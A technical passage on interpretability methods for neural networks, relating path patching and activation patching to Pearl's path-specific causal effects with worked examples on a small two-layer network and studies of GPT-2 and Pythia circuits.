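Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used the general method on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 1701 as the start year in the counterfactual input. Because greater-than depends on the MLPs, they treated each MLP as a separate node. After finding that MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, they patched two paths at once to learn what the attention layer just before MLP 10 contributes through that MLP. One path ran from the attention layer through MLP 10 directly to the logits, and the other passed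 through MLP 10 and then MLP 11 before reaching the logits. They kept the original input on the attention layer's direct connection to the logits.

### Avoiding the tree

Building the tree for a real network is usually impractical because each block with a skip connection doubles the number of paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) had already rewritten such networks as collections of paths in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Even GPT-2 small, with 24 blocks, has 2^24 paths, or about 16.8 million. An ordinary run evaluates each block once, while the full tree would need nearly 16.8 million block evaluations.

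Treating heads separately greatly increases the number of paths. Each attention layer then offers 13 routes (12 heads and the skip connection) and each MLP offers two (through it or around it), so there are 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion, paths even without distinguishing token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) left tree experiments out of their comparison of methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* because they are so often intractable.

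Most of the tree repeats the same computations, since every copy of the input is either x_r or x_c. When the changed paths are exactly those that use only a chosen set of edges, two runs are enough. The first run uses x_r and stores the value of every node. The second uses x_c, but replaces the value on every edge outside the chosen set with the value stored in the first run.

In the small network, the path of x3 uses the edges x → f0, f0 → A, A → f1 and f1 → Y, but not x → A or A → Y. The first run stores x = 1 and A = 3. In the second run, f0 computes 4, and A adds the stored 1 to get 5. Then f1 squares 5 to get 25, and Y adds the stored 3. The output is 28, as in the table, but each run used f0 and f1 only once.

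The shortcut works because the copies of a node in the tree take at most two values between them. Each copy has one route to the output. If that route uses an edge outside the chosen set, every path through the copy carries x_r, so the copy has the stored value. If the route stays inside the set, the copy has the same inputs as every other copy of that node whose route stays inside, so all of these copies share one new value.

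When the important paths form the edge subgraph, the same calculation works with the inputs reversed. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) use this reversed version in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* to evaluate circuits, subsets of a network's connections that supposedly produce a behaviour. They store the activations from the counterfactual input, run the network on the original input, and overwrite every edge outside the circuit. Their graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, which is manageable compared with the number of paths. *MechRL* (2026) and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) still use this method.

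Because a transformer's residual stream is a sum, a researcher can patch a single edge by changing one term of the sum for one recipient. *How To Do Patching Fast* describes subtracting the sender's current output from its stored output and adding the difference to that recipient's input only. In the small network, f0 gives 4 on x_c and 2 on x_r. Adding the difference of 2 to the input of f1 changes that input from 3 to 5, which again gives 25 + 3 = 28.

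Some sets of paths have no such shortcut. Suppose we change x3 and x0 but leave x2 and x1 alone. The copy of A that feeds f1 is then 4 + 1 = 5, and the copy that feeds Y is 2 + 2 = 4, so the output is 25 + 4 = 29. The paths of x3 and x0 together use every edge, so any edge subgraph that contains both also contains the other two. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives a transformer example, in which one path goes from a first-layer head through an MLP to a second-layer head, and another path connects a different pair of heads through the same MLP. The MLP has to run on two different mixtures of inputs, and both results have to reach the output. Pearl's edge subgraphs can't represent this either, and only the tree, or a calculation that keeps both versions of the MLP, gives the right answer.

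The name "path patching" now also covers simpler operations. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues define it as replacing the activation on a single edge from component i to component j and measuring the change in the output. This operation, which Miller and colleagues call edge patching, changes every path that uses the edge, whatever comes before i or after j. Unlike Wang and colleagues' method, it leaves out paths from i to j that pass through MLPs.

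### Splitting nodes into finer parts

The available paths depend on how a researcher draws the graph. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allow any rewriting of the graph that leaves the output the same for every input. For example, an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can replace the single node for a twelve-head layer with twelve nodes and claim that only some of them matter. A researcher can also split the activations by token position, so that a path can begin at one token and end at another.

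An activation vector can also be split into parts that sum to it. If a researcher thinks that only certain directions carry the relevant information, she can split the activation into its projection onto those directions and a remainder, and test each separately. She can also split it into its mean over a dataset and the deviation from that mean. The mean is the same for every input, so patching it changes nothing, and the test concerns only the deviation. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a paper on a related method, adds that if a formula predicts an activation, the activation can be split into the prediction and an error, and a researcher can hypothesize that only the prediction matters.

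These changes affect which claims a researcher can state, though not what the network computes. Conmy and colleagues similarly point out that the choice of edges determines which effects count as direct and which as mediated. Saying that a path is important therefore has a definite meaning only for a particular graph.

### One counterfactual input or several

A researcher could use a different counterfactual input for each path assumed to be unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same x_c for all of them, partly because of the rewritings just described. Splitting an unimportant node into parts that add up to the same function should not make the parts important. For example, f0(a) = 2a can be rewritten as 3a − a. If both parts receive x_c = 2, the sum is 6 − 2 = 4, which equals f0(2). If the first part receives 2 and the second receives 5, the sum is 6 − 5 = 1, which is neither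 f0(2) = 4 nor f0(5) = 10.

A network may also contain several components that do the same job, and a later node may average their outputs. If they all receive the same x_c, that average could occur in an ordinary run, but if each receives a different input, the average mixes results from unrelated inputs, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways.

Paths that cancel provide another argument. Suppose f0(x) = −x on the inputs under study, so f0(x) + x is always zero. Changing the input from 1 to 2 on only one of these two paths moves the sum to 1 or −1, so each path looks important when tested alone. Changing both to 2 leaves the sum at zero, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues want the test to count the pair as unimportant. They suggest that a layer might learn to erase irrelevant or harmful information this way. I think counting the pair as unimportant is reasonable for a claim about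 which paths account for the output on a given dataset. But someone who wants to know everything the network does will miss the erasing mechanism, and the two paths may not cancel on other inputs.

Using one x_c also saves time. If only x → A → f1 → Y is important in the small network, the calculation is f1(f0(x_c) + x_r) + f0(x_c) + x_c. The software computes f0(x_c) once and uses it twice, which it could not do if the two occurrences had different inputs.

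Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a more demanding test, in which the hypothesis must also specify what the important nodes compute. If a node supposedly checks only whether a number is greater than 3, the test may replace a 5 with an 8 even on an important path, and the behaviour should stay the same. By default, the test also draws separate random inputs for the unimportant parents of different nodes, which makes the hypothesis more specific but requires more inputs than the two that path patching uses.

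## How the network calculation matches Pearl's definition

Pearl's definition and path patching both send one value of the cause down some paths of a graph and another value down the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues match the two calculations as follows. The reference value x* is the original input x_r, the new value x is the counterfactual input x_c, and Pearl's unselected paths are the important paths of a path-patching hypothesis. They write that, with these substitutions, the path-specific effect is "exactly equal to" G_H(x_r, x_c), the output of the patched network. (They cite Pearl's 2001 paper as 2013, the year it was posted online.) The table adds some terms that their statement leaves out.

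| Pearl's definition | Path patching |
|---|---|
| Functions f_i and causal graph | The network's components and their connections |
| Background factors u | None, if the network has no internal randomness |
| Reference value x* | Original input x_r |
| New value x | Counterfactual input x_c |
| Selected paths, which carry x | Unimportant paths |
| Unselected paths, which carry x* | Important paths |
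| Outcome of the modified model at x | G_H(x_r, x_c) |
| Outcome at x* | G(x_r), the ordinary output |
| Path-specific effect | G_H(x_r, x_c) − G(x_r) |

### Why the selected paths are the unimportant ones

In path patching, Pearl's "selected" paths are the "unimportant" ones, whereas an epidemiologist selects the path she cares about. This is because the researcher hypothesises that certain paths make no difference to the output, and tests this by sending a change down only those paths. If the hypothesis is true, the output stays the same.

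Pearl's discrimination example already has this form. The accused employer claims that the arrow from gender to hiring is inactive, and the court tests this by changing gender along that arrow alone. A natural direct effect of zero supports the defence.

"Selected" describes the input a path receives, and "important" describes what the researcher believes about the path.

### A proof for sets of edges

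Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state the match without proving it. When an edge subgraph selects the paths, a short induction is enough.

Let g be a set of edges. Paths that use only edges in g receive x_c, and all other paths receive x_r. For each node V, let V* be its value in an ordinary run on x_r, and let V_g be its value in Pearl's modified model when X is x_c. We want to show that the tree's output is Y_g.

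As in the two-run shortcut, the copies of a node in the tree take at most two values. Which of them a copy has depends on the route ahead of it, meaning its single route to the output:

- If every edge on the route ahead belongs to g, the copy has the value V_g.
- If any edge on the route ahead lies outside g, the copy has the value V*.

The rule holds for the input. Each copy of the input starts a complete path. If all of that path's edges are in g, the copy holds x_c, which is the value of X in the modified model. Otherwise it holds x_r, which is x*.

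Now take a copy of a later node V, and assume the rule holds for all earlier nodes. Each input to this copy comes from a copy of some parent W. The route ahead of that parent copy is the edge W → V followed by the route ahead of this copy of V.

Suppose the route ahead of V contains an edge outside g. Then the route ahead of every parent copy contains that edge too, so every parent copy has the value W*. The function for V therefore receives the same inputs as in an ordinary run on x_r and returns V*.

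Suppose instead that the route ahead of V lies entirely in g. The parent copy then supplies W_g if the edge W → V also belongs to g, and W* otherwise. The function for V therefore combines the current values of its selected parents with the reference values of its excluded parents. This is the modified function of Definition 8, so it returns V_g.

The output node has no edges ahead of it, and hence none outside g. Its value is Y_g, which completes the proof.

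The rule also explains why an excluded edge carries its parent's value under x*. In the tree, every copy of the input that feeds into that edge is set to x_r, so the part of the tree leading to the edge is an ordinary run on x_r.

We can check the match on the small two-layer network with functions f0(a) = 2a and f1(a) = a² and a skip connection around each, using x_r = 1 and x_c = 2. To select the path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y, we leave out the edges x → A and A → Y. Under Definition 8, we then replace x by 1 in the function for A, and A by 3 in the function for Y.

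| Node | Original function | Value at x = 1 | Modified function | Modified value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 2x | 2 | 2x | 4 |
| A | f0 + x | 3 | f0 + 1 | 5 |
| f1 | A² | 9 | A² | 25 |
| Y | f1 + A | 12 | f1 + 3 | 28 |

The result is 28, the same as in the tree.

Activation patching also fits the definition. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a transformer by naming the edges to exclude. For an attention head, these are the skip connection around the head's layer and the edges from the layer's other heads into the residual stream. For an MLP, it is only the skip connection around it. In the small network, patching f0 amounts to excluding only x → A. A is then 4 + 1 = 5, and Y is 25 + 5 = 30, the same value we got earlier by replacing the output of f0.

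The proof requires a graph fine enough to represent the hypothesis. An attention head uses the residual stream three times, for its queries, keys and values. Definition 8 puts each parent of a function into one of two groups, so if the head is a single node, its values cannot receive x_c while its queries receive x_r. The researcher first has to make the three inputs separate nodes, an option Conmy and colleagues mention when they discuss how finely to divide a model.

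Two different edge subgraphs can also define the same effect, and therefore the same hypothesis. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove two rules for this, also by induction through the graph. If g excludes every edge out of a variable, one can exclude the edges into it instead without changing the effect. Excluding an edge also changes nothing if every path that reaches it has already crossed an excluded edge. In the small network, for example, excluding f0 → A has the same effect as excluding x → f0, because f0 has only one outgoing edge.

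### Where "exactly equal" is loose

Pearl defines the path-specific effect as the total effect in the modified model, which is G_H(x_r, x_c) minus the outcome at x*. The outcome at x* is the same in the modified and original models. In the example, G_H is 28 and the ordinary output is 12, so the path-specific effect is 28 − 12 = 16.

Papers on causal inference also use "effect" loosely, sometimes for a difference and sometimes for one term of it. In the introduction to his 2001 paper, Pearl writes the total effect as P(Y_x = y), the distribution of the outcome when X is x, but he defines it as a difference in the formal sections. Avin and colleagues define the path-specific effect as a difference, then use the same name for the first term alone in their first theorem. They have a good reason to concentrate on the first term, because the second is the outcome at x*, which an ordinary experiment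 can measure, so any difficulty lies in the first. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues probably had this looser usage in mind, since they describe Pearl's procedure as ending with a probability distribution over Y.

The missing subtraction does little harm in practice, because their test compares G_H(x_r, x_c) with G(x_r) anyway. The measure of dissimilarity may be the absolute difference between two numbers or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Pearl also mentions alternatives to a difference, namely ratios and proportional changes, when he defines the controlled direct effect. But the formulas that relate total, direct and indirect effects depend on terms that cancel when differences are added, and absolute values and KL divergences don't cancel in this way.

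Pearl's definition and the network calculation also average over different things. Pearl averages over u. In the pill example, all the women undergo the same change, from no pill to pill, but their backgrounds vary. A network study has no u and averages over pairs of inputs, so the change varies from one pair to the next.

We can put the second average into the form of the first by adding a switch T in front of the network. Let u be a pair (x_r, x_c) drawn at random, and let the switch pass on x_r when T = 0 and x_c when T = 1. The cause is now T, which always changes from 0 to 1, and averaging over pairs means averaging over u. Whether T represents anything interesting depends on the pairs. If x_c is always x_r with its names replaced by unrelated ones, changing T changes the names, but if x_r and x_c are unrelated passages, changing T only gives the network a different text.

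The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. In the small network, we can keep x_r = 1 and send three different counterfactual inputs down the path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y.

| Counterfactual input | Output | Path-specific effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4 + 1)² + 3 = 28 | 16 |
| 0 | (0 + 1)² + 3 = 4 | −8 |
| −1 | (−2 + 1)² + 3 = 4 | −8 |

Pearl's average keeps the sign of each change, so it is zero over these three pairs. The average absolute change is 32/3, or about 10.7. A researcher who wants to know whether the path ever matters needs the absolute average.

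The first figure is also useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, paired with prompts that ask which is smaller. A component that merely favours the more common word pushes towards the right answer in one prompt and the wrong one in the other. Averaging before comparing cancels that component's contribution, so the result better reflects the model's knowledge of animals, but real errors can cancel in the same way.

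### Path sets that no set of edges selects

The proof depends on g being a set of edges, but path patching allows any set of paths. For example, sending x_c down only the paths of x3 and x0 gave 29 in the tree. Those two paths use all six edges of the graph, so the only edge subgraph that contains both is the whole graph. Definition 8 then leaves the model unmodified and gives 42, the output for x_c.

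The induction fails at node A because it relies on each node having a single new value, V_g, besides its value under x_r. Here the copy of A that feeds f1 has the value 5 and the copy that feeds Y has the value 4, while A has the value 3 in the ordinary run. No rule that switches edges on and off can produce both 5 and 4.

Causal inference has the same problem, and statisticians have solved it in much the same way. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, write Y(π, a, a′) for the outcome when the treatment has the value a along every path in a set π and a′ along all other paths. Their example is a trial in which 1,249 unemployed people received invitations to job-search workshops and 552 received a booklet. The workshops (A) may raise participants' confidence (L), which may help them find work (M), and all three may affect their mental health (Y). If π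 contains only the path A → M → Y, the outcome is

Y(a′, L(a′), M(a, L(a′))).

The treatment appears four times in this expression, once for each path from A to Y, and only the occurrence for the chosen path has the value a. This is the same step as numbering the four occurrences of x in the formula for the small network. In this notation, G_H(x_r, x_c) is Y(π, x_c, x_r), where π is the set of unimportant paths.

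In the job-search example, an edge subgraph would have been enough. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) explains what happens when it is not. The paper studies repeated treatments, such as smoking over many years, which may affect blood pressure through body weight measured at several times. Its definition works backwards from the outcome and labels each version of a variable by the route it takes to the outcome. If M affects Y both directly and through L, then M^(Y) is the version of M that goes directly to Y, M^(L,Y) is the version that goes to L, and the two can have different values.

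For the network, this labelling gives A^(f1,Y) = 5 and A^(Y) = 4. The versions that Ou and colleagues define are the copies that Treeify makes. They specify that all versions of a variable share the same function and the same random error. Copies of a network node share their weights automatically, but if the network has internal randomness, they must also share the same random draw. Otherwise the tree's output could differ from the network's even when every path carries the same input.

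*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* ranks these operations by generality. A node intervention gives a variable one value for all purposes. An edge intervention can give it a different value for each outgoing arrow, and a path intervention can give it a different value for each outgoing path. Each kind includes the one before it as a special case. The tree's four-input function G_T calculates the outcome of a path intervention on x, which is the most general kind.

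An edge intervention in this sense differs from an edge subgraph because the investigator chooses the value on each edge, whereas in Definition 8 an excluded edge carries whatever value its parent has under x*. That value varies from person to person in a population, so no single constant can replace it, but in a network without randomness it is one known number for each input, such as the stored A = 3 in the small network.

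### Circuits as the selected paths

The correspondence also holds with the roles of the two inputs swapped. Let x* be the counterfactual input x_c and let x be the original input x_r. In Pearl's definition, the edge subgraph then has to select the important paths, and the subtracted term becomes G(x_c). The output it is subtracted from stays the same, because the network still receives x_c along the unimportant paths and x_r along the rest.

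This second reading is the natural one for circuits. When Conmy and colleagues overwrite every edge outside a circuit with its value on x_c, they apply Definition 8, with the circuit's edges as g and x_c as x*. According to a footnote, the stored values come from a run of the unmodified model on x_c. Definition 8 likewise takes the values of excluded parents from the original model, not the modified one.

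Suppose a researcher claims that the path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y is the whole circuit, reversing the earlier hypothesis that this path is unimportant. The excluded edge x → A carries 2, and the excluded edge A → Y carries 6, the value of A on x_c. With the original input 1 on the circuit, f0 is 2, A is 2 + 2 = 4, f1 is 16, and Y is 16 + 6 = 22.

The network ordinarily outputs 42 on x_c and 12 on x_r. Restoring the original input along the circuit alone moves the output from 42 to 22, a path-specific effect of −20. Restoring it everywhere moves the output to 12, a total effect of −30. If the circuit fully accounted for the output, the two effects would be equal.

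Researchers usually report the remaining gap, which here is 10. Conmy and colleagues measure it as the KL divergence between the full model's output on x_r and the circuit's output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues define faithfulness as the full model's output minus the output after patching every component outside the circuit, so zero means a perfect circuit. In Pearl's terms, this difference is the total effect minus the effect along the paths the circuit leaves active.

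Which paths those are depends on how the researcher treats the circuit's edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compare two methods. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the circuit search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps all outgoing edges of every node where at least one selected edge starts. They write that most circuit studies work at the node level.

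The two methods can give different outputs for the same circuit. In the small network, the selected edges start at x, f0, A and f1. Keeping all outgoing edges of these four nodes restores the entire graph, so the output is 12 and the circuit appears to match the full network perfectly. Keeping only the selected edges gives 22.

Real models show large gaps as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". A circuit's apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation. Because the gap can be this large, a faithfulness score means little unless one knows which edges stayed active. Both scores measure path-specific effects,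 but for different edge subgraphs, and only the edge-level score is for the subgraph that the researcher claims to have found.

### When neither reading gives an edge subgraph

The small network has four paths, because a path goes either through or around f0 and then either through or around f1. There are therefore 16 ways to choose which paths receive x_c. An edge subgraph restricts the route at each layer independently, so it cannot allow the path through both layers and the path around both without also allowing the two paths that go through only one layer. For each of the 16 choices, the table shows whether an edge subgraph can select the paths that receive x_c, as the first reading requires, or the paths that keep x_r, as the second requires.

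| Paths that receive x_c | Number of choices | First reading (x* = x_r) | Second reading (x* = x_c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or all four | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Both paths through, or both around, the same layer | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Any single path | 4 | Yes | No |
| Any three paths | 4 | No | Yes |
| The paths of x3 and x0, or those of x2 and x1 | 2 | No | No |

The third row gives the hypothesis that only x → f0 → A → f1 → Y is unimportant. It fits the first reading but not the second, because the three important paths use every edge. The fourth row gives the hypothesis that only this path is important, which fits only the second reading. For the last two choices, the paths that receive x_c cover the whole graph, and so do the paths that keep x_r, so no edge subgraph represents the experiment in either direction.

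These restrictions limit what a search for circuits can find. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues removes edges one at a time and returns those that remain, so it can only return hypotheses that fit the second reading. In this network, it could return only 10 of the 16 possible hypotheses. For example, it could not return the hypothesis that exactly three of the four paths matter.

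## The reference value and the choice of comparison input

An investigator studying the pill will naturally use a woman not taking it as the reference. Prompts have no such neutral state, so a researcher comparing the two prompts about Matthew and Robert may use either as the reference value x*. The choice affects the result because, in Pearl's definition, x* is both the value from which the investigator measures change and the value that the unselected paths carry while the selected paths change.

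The hiring example shows the reference value's second role. Pearl takes men as the reference, so the natural direct effect of gender is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. Suppose an employer hires every qualified man and nobody else, and that half of the men and a fifth of the women are qualified. Treating men as women lowers their hiring rate from 50 per cent to zero. With women as the reference, treating women as men raises their hiring rate from zero to 20 per cent. The employer is equally biased in both calculations, but the effects differ in size because the path through qualifications uses men's qualifications in the first and women's in the second.

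The two-layer network lets us pull the two jobs apart. With f0(a) = 2a and f1(a) = a², its four-input form is

G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = (2x3 + x2)² + 2x1 + x0.

Let the path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y, which starts at x3, change from a to b while the other three paths carry c. The output changes by

(2b + c)² − (2a + c)² = 4(b − a)(a + b + c).

The copies x1 and x0 drop out because the network adds their contributions after the squaring. Pearl's definition uses x* for both a and c. If we keep a and c separate and change the path's input from 1 to 2, the effect is 12 + 4c. This is 16 when the other paths carry 1, 20 when they carry 2, and zero when they carry −3. If f1 multiplied its input by a constant instead of squaring it, c would cancel and x* would serve only as a baseline.

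Swapping the inputs therefore changes the size of the effect as well as its sign. With a and c both equal to x*, the formula gives the two effects found earlier, 16 when x* = 1 and −20 when x* = 2. The difference in size comes from the interaction between this path and the others.

### The effect through the remaining paths

Pearl's Theorem 3 relates an indirect effect to the direct effect of the reverse change, and the same algebra works for any set of paths. Let π be the set, let π̄ be all the other paths, and let Y(π, a, b) be the output when the paths in π carry a and the others carry b. Putting x on π and x* elsewhere is the same as putting x* on π̄ and x elsewhere, so

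Y(π, x, x*) = Y(π̄, x*, x).

Adding and subtracting this mixed output splits the total effect in two:

Y_x − Y_x* = [Y(π, x, x*) − Y_x*] − [Y(π̄, x*, x) − Y_x].

The first bracket is the effect through π of moving from x* to x, and the second is the effect through the remaining paths of moving back from x to x*. The total effect therefore equals the effect through a set of paths minus the reverse effect through the remaining paths.

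In the network, let π contain only the path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y, with x* = 1 and x = 2. The mixed output is 28 and the output at x* is 12, so the effect through π is 28 − 12 = 16. For the reverse effect, we start from the output at x, which is 42, and put 1 on the other three paths. This gives 28 again, so the reverse effect is 28 − 42 = −14. The identity gives 16 − (−14) = 30, which equals the total effect, 42 − 12.

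We can think of this change as happening in two steps. Changing the chosen path first adds 16, and changing the other three then adds 14. In the opposite order, the other three add 10 and the chosen path then adds 20. Both orders end at 42, but the amount attributed to the chosen path depends on the order.

Pearl's edge subgraphs can't express the −14, because the three remaining paths together use every edge of the graph. The identity requires the tree, or another definition that allows any set of paths. This problem does not arise in Theorem 3 because, in a graph with one mediator, the direct arrow and the indirect path share no edge.

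The identity also shows what a successful path-patching test establishes. Suppose that sending x_c down the supposedly unimportant paths leaves the output unchanged. The forward effect through those paths is then zero, so the reverse effect through the important paths must account for the whole difference in output between the two inputs. This means that a network receiving x_c everywhere will return to its original output if only the important paths are switched back to x_r. The test does not establish what would happen if the important paths received x_c and the unimportant ones kept x_r, which requires running the experiment with the inputs exchanged.

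### Noising and denoising

Researchers who patch activations usually call x_r the clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and x_c the corrupted prompt. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into a clean run, so x* is x_r. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, so x* is x_c. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests whether the activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, but warn that neither result implies the other.

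Their simplest case is a component C that gives the right output only if two earlier components, A and B, are both right. In a corrupted run, repairing only one of them does nothing, because the other is still wrong. In a clean run, damaging either one breaks the behaviour. Noising therefore finds both A and B, while denoising finds neither. The example of the aspirin patient, who recovers only with both drug and aspirin, has the same structure. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Repairing either one restores the behaviour, while damaging one has no effect as long as the other is intact.

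In a longer example, an imaginary circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron.

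Restoring that one neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", even though the corrupted run contains neither "Nobel" nor "Peace". The neuron's stored value comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact, so it already reflects their effects. A successful denoising patch on a late component therefore gives little information about how much of the earlier network the behaviour depends on.

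Patching connections shows more of the circuit. To restore the behaviour in a corrupted run (denoising), a researcher has to restore two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. To preserve it in a clean run while corrupting as much as possible (noising), she has to leave those two intact, along with the connection from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit and noising finds all of it.

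### One patched run with two names

The two references are also why papers use the same name for different quantities. In a single patched run, the network receives x_r, but one component, M, has the value it would have on x_c. The output is Y(x_r, M(x_c)).

If x_r is the reference value, the cause stays at x* while the mediator takes the value it would have under x. Subtracting the ordinary output gives Pearl's natural indirect effect of moving from x_r to x_c:

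Y(x_r, M(x_c)) − Y(x_r).

If x_c is the reference value, the same run has the cause at x and the mediator at its value under x*. Subtracting in the other order gives the total indirect effect of moving from x_c to x_r:

Y(x_r) − Y(x_r, M(x_c)).

The two quantities differ only in sign. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues follow Pearl and call the first quantity the natural indirect effect "when moving from x_r to x_c". Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) do the same in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, keeping the clean input as the reference. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the corrupted input as the baseline and call the second quantity the natural indirect effect. They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and acknowledge in a footnote that Pearl called it the natural indirect effect.

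Patching f0 in the small network, with x_r = 1 and x_c = 2, shows how the names line up.

| | Noising f0 | Denoising f0 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the rest of the network | 1 | 2 |
| Value given to f0 | 4 | 2 |
| Patched output | (4 + 1)² + 4 + 1 = 30 | (2 + 2)² + 2 + 2 = 20 |
| Natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense | 30 − 12 = 18, from 1 to 2 | 20 − 42 = −22, from 2 to 1 |
| Name and value in Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Natural indirect effect, 12 − 30 = −18 | Pure indirect effect, 20 − 42 = −22 |

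Natural indirect effects of 18 in one paper and −18 in another may come from the same experiment, but effects of 18 and −22 come from different experiments.

The words "noising" and "denoising" can also be ambiguous, because corrupting one set of paths in a clean run produces the same mixture of inputs as restoring all the other paths in a corrupted run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues list the circuit-search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues as an example of noising, while Méloux and colleagues write that it measures restoration. Both descriptions fit, since the edges it removes can be seen as noised and the edges it keeps as restored. When comparing two papers, it is safer to check which input the unpatched part of the network received and which output the authors subtracted than to rely on the labels.

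### What the comparison input changes

The reference value is the starting point of the comparison, and the second input determines which difference the comparison tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". An Italian version changes the language but not the fact to be recalled, so patching from it locates the components that represent the language. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, so patching from it locates the components that deal with landmarks and recall facts about them. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" locates the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum to recall.

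Small changes in the wording of the comparison input can change which attention heads look important. Take "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary", the second name. If the second sentence begins with "Mary" instead, the answer becomes "John", the first name. If the two names are swapped throughout, the answer also becomes "John", but John is now the second name. A head that represents only the position of the answer will change its output in the first case but not in the second, so the second comparison input would make it look unimportant, however much the model relies on it.

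Multiple-choice questions have a similar ambiguity, because a model could keep track of where the right answer is or of which letter belongs to it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two counterfactuals for this reason, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, change the position of the answer, the letters, or both. One of their questions asks for the colour of a brown box and offers A gray, B black, C white and D brown. Suppose a researcher patches an activation from a counterfactual version into a run on this question. The table shows the answer she should expect if the activation carries the position of the right option, and if it carries the letter. (The particular letters and positions are illustrative.)

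| Counterfactual question | If the activation carries the position | If it carries the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Brown moves to second place, letters A to D | B | B |
| Brown stays fourth, letters W to Z | D | Z |
| Brown moves to second place, letters W to Z | B | X |

The first counterfactual cannot separate the two hypotheses. The second can, but if the model still answers D, the activation may carry either the position or nothing relevant. Only the third produces a different answer in each of the three cases.

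Mueller and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. In the sentence about John and Mary, replacing a name with a random one turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name, which differs slightly from producing the right name. They fix one set of counterfactuals for their benchmark because scores would otherwise not be comparable.

An input that differs in wording but not in its answer is useful for checking a circuit but not for finding one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit research, therefore offers different inputs for the two tasks. To find a circuit, it can swap the name or fact on which the answer depends. To check a circuit, it can add a distracting phrase or paraphrase the question, and the circuit's effect should survive the change. The software warns users who try to find a circuit with a paraphrase.

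### Samples, noise, means and zeros

Several alternatives are easier than writing a matched prompt by hand. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mention another example from the same dataset, a corrupted version of the original input, the average of the dataset's inputs, and an input of zeros. Another example from the dataset is at least a realistic input, but it usually differs from the original in many ways at once, so patching from it finds components that respond to any of those differences.

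Adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, does not even require choosing an example. However, the noise has no definite meaning, and the amount matters. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, with only slightly less noise than the best-known study used, the model may still recover the right answer, leaving no broken behaviour to restore.

Using an average or a vector of zeros departs only slightly from Pearl's definition, provided that it goes in at the input. The network's functions accept any vector, including one that corresponds to no text, so the average embedding is a possible value of X and can serve as x or x*. The network then computes every later activation on the paths that carry this value, so all the formulas above still apply.

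Overwriting internal activations with their averages is different, because the resulting run may not correspond to any choice of x*. Suppose the dataset for the small network contains only the inputs 1 and 2. On these, A is 3 and 6, with an average of 4.5, and f1 is 9 and 36, with an average of 22.5. But when A is 4.5, f1 is 4.5² = 20.25, so no input produces both averages at once.

Such a run still measures the causal effect of setting the activations to chosen constants. This resembles the controlled direct effect, for which somebody chooses the patient's dose of aspirin. The run does not measure how much of the prompt's influence passes through the activations, because no change of prompt would have given them those values. Vaidvanathan and colleagues make this point about Wang and colleagues' original study of the sentence with Mary and John, which replaced heads' outputs with averages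 over many prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used a specific counterfactual prompt in their own experiments because the averages do not define a pure indirect effect.

Zero has the same problem, usually in a worse form. Heimersheim and Nanda consider an average slightly more principled, because zero is not inherently a neutral activation. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score chatbot answers, uses the preferred and rejected answers to a question as the clean and corrupted inputs. It recommends zeros only when no such pair is available, and warns that they take the model outside its normal range of activations. Mueller and colleagues use the same concern to argue for counterfactual inputs in general, since these set a component only to values it would actually take. This argument applies to each component separately, so a path-patching run can still combine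 values that never occur together, as when f0 is 4 on one route and 2 on another.

### Numbers or not numbers

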